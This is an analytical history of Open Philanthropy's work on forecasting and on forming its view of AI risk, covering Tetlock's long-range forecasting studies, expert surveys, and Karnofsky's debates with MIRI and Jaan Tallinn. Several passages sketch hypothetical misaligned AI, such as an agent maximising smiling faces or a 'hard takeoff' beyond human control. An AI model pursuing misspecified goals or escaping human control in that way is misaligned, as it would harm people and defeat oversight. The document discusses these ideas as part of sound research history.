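Open Philanthropy had the idea for its calibration software before it spoke to Tetlock, and it hired a different company, Spark Wave, to build it. In *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts* (October 2016), Muehlhauser described a training webinar whose two other participants began grossly overconfident and ended perfectly calibrated. The app wasn't released until December 2018. Muehlhauser wrote in *Reflections on the Development of "Calibrate Your Judgment"* (2018) that neither Open Philanthropy nor Spark Wave had made it a priority, and work often stopped for weeks. Good questions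 were also harder to find than he had expected, because most of the thousands of trivia questions they licensed were too easy or too hard. After the release, Open Philanthropy removed hundreds more that were badly worded.

Muehlhauser's 2016 list of what the funder was doing or considering also included prediction markets, sessions with a facilitator, and forecasts about grants. The funder was working on its general forecasting skill, but the list didn't include three methods Tetlock had suggested in March for long-term questions: question clusters, adversarial collaboration, and an outside forecaster to compare the staff with. By then the funder had published a long-range forecast of its own, a 10% chance that a particular kind of advanced AI would arrive within 20 years.

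### Was five years really the limit?

Muehlhauser spent some of the next three years looking for evidence on forecasts of ten years or more. He found it hard to learn much from past forecasts. Many were too vague to score, such as a 1964 prediction that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Few forecasters had said how confident they were. He commissioned a new study of old forecasts, but it was also hard to learn from. He conceded that most of the funder's own forecasts were imprecise and that staff wrote them quickly.

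He also found that people were overstating Tetlock's results. When Tetlock published his main study of political experts in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due. Accuracy declined towards chance at around five years, but by less than Muehlhauser had assumed.

Most of the remaining forecasts, including most of the 25-year ones, had reached their target dates by 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored predictions from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would openly become nuclear powers and which borders would change. On nuclear weapons, specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034 across the 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts, compared with 0.057 for other forecasters. They even beat a formula that used the true frequency of such events, which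 nobody could have known in advance. On borders, specialists had no advantage, and errors grew about 2.5 times as fast as on nuclear weapons as forecasts looked further ahead.

The study was small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and Tetlock and colleagues chose things that change slowly to give forecasters a better chance. AI doesn't change slowly, so the result gives little reason for confidence in predictions of when it will reach a given level. But it does contradict the sweeping version of the five-year limit. Tetlock and his co-authors now write that the earlier research did not show forecasting beyond three or five years to be futile, because it had no data bearing directly on the question. Tetlock had been more categorical with Berger in 2014. Open Philanthropy helped pay for the analysis, and in the acknowledgements Tetlock and his co-authors credit Muehlhauser's prodding,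 without which the paper "might never have been written".

Prieto's *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (2022), a review of the funder's own forecasts, includes the heading "Longer time horizons don't hurt accuracy". The funder only began recording forecasts about its grants in 2016, so the longest forecasts it could have scored by 2022 covered about six years.

### Forecasts of AI risk since then

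The funder kept supporting Tetlock. In 2017 it recommended $1.55 million for a system to improve group reasoning, according to Open Philanthropy's *University of Pennsylvania — Philip Tetlock's "Making Conversations Smarter, Faster" Forecasting Project* (2017). *University of Pennsylvania — Forecasting Tournament Planning* records another $275,000 in October 2021 for his team to plan a possible large tournament on distant and hard-to-define events. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, with which Tetlock is affiliated, ran a tournament on long-term threats to humanity. This tournament closely fits the plan, though the grant description doesn't name it.

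By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well overall, and much better than educated members of the public, but both groups underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, looked only at AI over 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress. The AI experts' better results fit Tetlock's 2016 remark that insiders usually forecast their own field better than outside generalists.

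The Forecasting Research Institute also surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public every month. In April and May 2026, most experts expected artificial general intelligence before 2100, and their median date if it does arrive by then was 2050 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). To avoid the problem of defining it, the institute asked when more than half of the panel would agree that such AI exists.

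The Forecasting Research Institute reported the next survey, on harm from AI, in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster a 70% chance, that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. By Tetlock's 2014 standard, the estimates for 2100 aren't credible, because many of the panel won't live to see whether they were right.

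The survey combines Wright's scenarios with the probabilities he distrusted. Some of its questions also work much like Tetlock's clusters, though the similarity may be coincidental. For example, the median expert expected Americans to report $25 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI for 2026 if AI progress is slow, and $31 billion if it is rapid.

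## How the conversations entered the funder's view of AI risk

Holden Karnofsky had been arguing about AI for years before his colleagues interviewed Tom Mitchell or Philip Tetlock. He argued mostly with the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit that renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. GiveWell's followers kept asking whether they should donate to the institute. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), Karnofsky admitted that all he knew about the subject came from two blogs and the institute's president.

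### Arguing with the Singularity Institute

In February 2011 Karnofsky interviewed Jasen Murray and others at the institute, which was then spending about $500,000 a year. Karnofsky (2011) accepted that an AI with the wrong goals could threaten humanity's survival, but doubted that this team could do anything about it. Famous researchers mostly ignored the institute's arguments, and the best-placed people he knew disagreed with them. He wanted some proof of the team's ability, such as a commercial speech recognition program. The staff worried that publishing useful insights might bring dangerous AI closer.

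Some of the institute's supporters had told Karnofsky that even an infinitesimal chance of success would justify the work, because so much was at stake. Both he and the institute rejected this argument, known as "Pascal's mugging". Karnofsky agreed that his next conversation would be with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who had spent several days in the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal of the institute's ideas and found none.

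Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published an edited transcript of a phone call and six weeks of emails. Tallinn gave a double-digit percentage chance that humanity would die in an AI disaster. Karnofsky thought the first general AI would probably work like Google Maps, and he sketched such a program in code. The program takes the user's goal, predicts the result of each possible action, scores the results and reports the best action. It never carries out the action, so he saw little need for research on giving it friendly goals. He was more worried that somebody would use it to take over the world.

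Tallinn replied that it would be trivial to add a loop that acts on the program's answers, and that competing groups would be under pressure not to leave their AI idle while it waited for a human. He restated Karnofsky's position as more than 99% confidence that three things would all be true: the first general AI would be of this kind, it would have no harmful side effects, and nobody would use it to build another kind. Tallinn himself put the probability of all three at less than 10%. Karnofsky said the restatement wasn't exactly his position but might be close enough.

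Tallinn had the stronger argument. Karnofsky had written that connecting Google Maps to your car was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person", but AI companies evidently were tempted to build systems that act on their own. By 2025, Open Philanthropy was reporting that AI agents could operate a browser or a computer for some tasks without human supervision.

The emails also show an interviewee editing his own words, which the usual conversation notes would not reveal. Karnofsky noticed that the revised text omitted a remark Tallinn had made on the call, that it was very important to prevent a "hard takeoff", an advance in AI too fast for people to react to. Tallinn said he had been trying to be more precise. In his new wording, he called hard takeoffs dangerous but still didn't say that preventing them was important.

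Dario Amodei was also on the call, four years before Open Philanthropy relied on him as a science adviser. Tallinn had compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb. Amodei suspected that this whole picture was wrong and that ideas like "friendly AI" might not apply to what actually happened.

A year later, Karnofsky set out his full case against funding the institute in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He drew a distinction between tools and agents, and cited the institute's lack of impressive endorsements. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, read a draft and said each complaint was either correct or one the institute had not clearly answered.

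In October 2013 Karnofsky brought Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt to a meeting with MIRI. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) opens with Karnofsky saying that the three of them often talked about MIRI's bad strategy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's best-known researcher, gave the example of an AI that maximises the number of smiling faces instead of human happiness, and so fills the universe with smiling faces. According to MIRI's summary (2014), Amodei and Steinhardt found this whole class of failure implausible.

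By January 2014 Karnofsky was much closer to funding something. In MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014), he says that existential risks look neglected and adds, "I think we're probably going to do something", although he and MIRI still disagreed about AI. The conversation took place a month before Alexander Berger interviewed Mitchell and Stuart Russell.

In emails with Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser early that year, Karnofsky explained his reservations. He compared MIRI's claims to a get-rich-quick scheme, which a sensible outsider rejects without finding the exact flaw. The impressive technical people he had met through GiveWell thought MIRI's arguments were wrong. Even so, he guessed that MIRI was "onto something important". Muehlhauser expected that after 1,000 hours of study Karnofsky would agree that AI and biosecurity were the big problems. Both later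 became priorities at Open Philanthropy, and Muehlhauser joined its staff.

### What the 2015 report rests on

Open Philanthropy published its cause report on AI in August 2015. The staff wrote that conversations with researchers had been their main source on recent progress in AI. But only one of the report's 51 footnotes quotes the interviews with the three professors, and that footnote gives Russell's view of how hard it is to specify a machine's goals.

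Open Philanthropy lists the Mitchell and Dietterich notes among its sources, and a footnote names both men as signatories of an open letter, but none of the footnotes mentions their doubts. The report also leaves out Paul Christiano's advice that a safety-minded funder should enter the field, so it didn't omit only sceptics' views. Open Philanthropy (2015) described its interview with him as part of the same investigation.

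The report's main claims have quite different kinds of support:

| Claim | What the staff cite |
|---|---|
| It is hard to specify an AI's goals safely | Russell's published notes and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* |
| Humans dominate other species because of their intelligence, so a more intelligent AI could dominate humans | The staff's own impressions, with credit to Yudkowsky and Bostrom |
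| Machine learning has made more progress on acquiring knowledge than on acquiring values | Reading, informal conversations and a public essay by Steinhardt |
| Governments could use AI to analyse surveillance data | A conversation with Amodei |
| Military and political misuse may matter as much as loss of control | A conversation with Amodei |
| Safety research could help even decades before advanced AI | A conversation with Amodei |

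Readers can check most of what came from Steinhardt, because the footnotes quote his essay at length. Amodei reviewed and approved the paragraphs on surveillance and misuse, much as an interviewee approves a note, but there is no note that readers can use to check what came from him.

This matters most for the claim about early research, since a funder could accept the rest of the report and still decide to wait. The staff thought the largest risks were probably at least a couple of decades away, so others might do the important work later and make early efforts redundant. They reasonably answered that some risks could arrive sooner, that a mature research field takes years to build, and that early work could shape the field. Russell had told Berger something similar about how long the groundwork would take, so the staff could have cited a published note.

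The report also omits a disagreement. It uses Bostrom's paperclip example, which is very close to Yudkowsky's smiling faces. Its background section links to the 2013 meeting but doesn't mention that the funder's two main advisers had found such failures implausible. Steinhardt may have changed his mind by 2015. He argued in his essay that a machine can discover false beliefs when its predictions fail, but may never get evidence that its values are wrong.

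The staff admitted that "not all notes are public" and promised extensive notes from one conversation about progress in AI. These are probably the notes from Karnofsky's two sessions with Chris Olah, Amodei and Steinhardt in spring 2015, since those cover machine learning's research areas, past uses and possible future uses (Open Philanthropy, 2015). If so, the promised notes were published, but two of the three people interviewed were the advisers the report already relied on.

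### Testing the funder's case

The staff concluded that the risks were plausible, the stakes enormous and the uncertainty extreme, and that this combination favoured preparing. Their argument isn't Pascal's mugging, because they didn't think the probability of catastrophe was infinitesimal. But they never said how high they thought it was, and a 10% chance would justify far more spending than a 0.1% chance.

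Open Philanthropy had also looked for people with sophisticated arguments that the risks weren't worth preparing for. Mitchell and Dietterich don't really fit that description, since both saw some value in studying the subject, and this may be why their doubts are missing. Those doubts were still relevant to how likely the risks were, and so to how much a funder should spend.

Instead, the staff took an online discussion of *Superintelligence* on Edge.org as representative of the sceptics and found their arguments "largely unconvincing". They agreed with Russell, who took part in it, that many critics were attacking weak arguments, such as the idea that a conscious AI would turn evil. The complaint is fair, but answering weak objections does little to show that no strong ones exist. The report doesn't answer each critic. For a fuller reply, Open Philanthropy referred readers to a collection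 of objections and answers by Muehlhauser, and disclosed that he had led MIRI and now worked for GiveWell.

The staff's reasoning about the open letter is weaker. Leading AI researchers signed the letter in early 2015, calling for more research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and an attached document mentioned loss of control among many other topics. The staff weren't sure whether the signatories meant to endorse research on loss of control. They saw an endorsement as a reason to take the risk more seriously, but they also counted the lack of one as a reason for concern, because it would suggest that experts weren't paying attention to the risk.

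Experts' inattention to a risk is a good reason to investigate it, but hardly evidence that it is real. The staff also had better evidence of what some signatories thought, because Berger had interviewed three of them. Mitchell and Dietterich had both considered the problem and doubted that it was likely or near, but still thought it deserved some work.

The report's evidence on timing comes from a survey of AI researchers that Vincent Müller and Bostrom published in 2014. Many respondents gave a 10% chance that within ten years machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The staff said they hadn't vetted these judgments and weren't sure how much weight to give them, but concluded that very powerful AI "could exist relatively soon".

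The report doesn't mention that Tetlock had told Berger that experts struggle to predict anything five or more years away. His warning undermines the 10% figure and Mitchell's 20 to 40 years equally. If AI can't be forecast a decade ahead, nobody can rule out its early arrival, so the staff's cautious conclusion still holds. But they couldn't use the survey to say how likely early arrival was. Ten years after Müller and Bostrom published it, no machine could do most human jobs. A 10% forecast therefore gets an excellent Brier score of 0.01, but one result is almost no evidence of whether 10% was the right number.

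### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

For years, Karnofsky's main question about AI risk was why so few people with relevant expertise seemed worried. Karnofsky (2016) explains in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he had guessed the experts had strong reasons for being unconcerned and weren't bothering to argue. He came to believe that no academic field had the relevant expertise.

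The longer version, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, explains what changed his mind. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in AI. They gave him the impression that their colleagues were uninterested in the risks or afraid of looking unserious, and didn't necessarily have concrete reasons to dismiss the risks. In June 2014, after the interviews with the three professors, he wrote that the field was probably neglecting a problem worth working on.

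He calls the reception of *Superintelligence* the most dramatic influence. He had skimmed the book before its release, thought its message was much like MIRI's, and expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead it got a lot of favourable attention. The criticisms he saw didn't persuade him, and he saw no AI researcher use the distinction he had drawn between tools and agents.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks, organised a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Open Philanthropy had paused its investigation to wait for it. Reports from the conference convinced Karnofsky that there were no strong hidden counterarguments.

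He also gives smaller reasons. Progress in machine learning suggested that agents might be easier to build than tools and that their workings would be hard to inspect. MIRI had become better run. He had come to think more highly of effective altruists, and he shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who knew many of them. He thought his changing social circle was a relatively minor factor.

The public notes explain only a small part of how Open Philanthropy formed its view of AI risk. Karnofsky expected to fund work on existential risks before Berger interviewed any of the professors, and he mentions those interviews in a single sentence. The Russell interview deserves more credit than he gives it. He lists Russell's agreement that there was a "value alignment problem" as part of the reaction to *Superintelligence*, but Russell had explained the problem to Berger in February 2014, months before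 the book came out. The contacts in San Francisco and the reports from Puerto Rico seem to have mattered more, but readers can't examine them.

Karnofsky's new explanation for the experts' silence is better than his old one, because by then he had asked around and heard few good objections. Its drawback is that if nobody in mainstream computer science counts as an expert on the risks, the funder has little reason to heed a professor's doubts and will tend to learn from people who already take the risks seriously. He wrote that key staff at MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had thought about these issues more than successful machine learning researchers had. This is probably true, but people who believe a problem is serious are also more likely to spend years thinking about it.

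One of his supporting reasons also looks weaker now. In January 2014 he told MIRI that the track record of "visualizing where it's all going is really bad". By 2016 he thought past futurists had been accurate enough that long-range forecasting wasn't futile. Muehlhauser's later attempt to learn from old forecasts gave that view little support.

### Grants and later research

By early 2015 Karnofsky believed the risk was real, but he worried that the new attention meant the field no longer needed his money. The Future of Life Institute was distributing $10 million from Elon Musk, and about 300 applicants had asked it for nearly $100 million in total. Open Philanthropy studied this grant programme closely and decided to help fund it. It then hired the researcher Daniel Dewey to survey the field.

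In 2016 Karnofsky called AI risk an outstanding philanthropic opportunity. That year, he and his colleagues estimated at least a 10% chance that "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, would arrive by 2036. Open Philanthropy later said that this had felt very bold. Its early grants paid for academic research, new policy institutions and training, and the recipients often disagreed with one another about the risks.

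Joe Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, on how much computing power it takes to match the human brain, used interviews for a more specific purpose. According to Open Philanthropy, he used four methods to estimate the answer. He also cited published notes from conversations with experts. Karnofsky had said in 2016 that staff would still tend to publish interviews like these, which were part of investigating a particular question.

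The same year, his colleague Ajeya Cotra used the brain as one of her benchmarks when she forecast when transformative AI would arrive. She estimated how much computing power it would take to train such a system, and then when a company or government could afford it, given better algorithms, cheaper computing and larger budgets.

An error in the brain estimate can therefore change the forecast date. Suppose the computing power a leading company can afford doubles every year, and the amount needed for training rises in proportion to the brain estimate. An estimate ten times too high would make the forecast date about 3.3 years too late, because a tenfold increase takes about 3.3 doublings. That is a modest effect for such a large error, so Cotra's method can tolerate a good deal of disagreement among neuroscientists.

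Outside authors have made little documented use of the AI notes, mostly in online discussion. In 2011, members of the rationality forum LessWrong discussed both of Karnofsky's interviews from that year. *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn* reports Karnofsky's conclusion that he and Tallinn disagreed more about philosophy and how people would use AI than about computer science. In *GiveWell.org interviews SIAI*, one reader was surprised that nobody had addressed Karnofsky's main point that the institute didn't seem to be doing anything particularly impressive even if all its premises were right.
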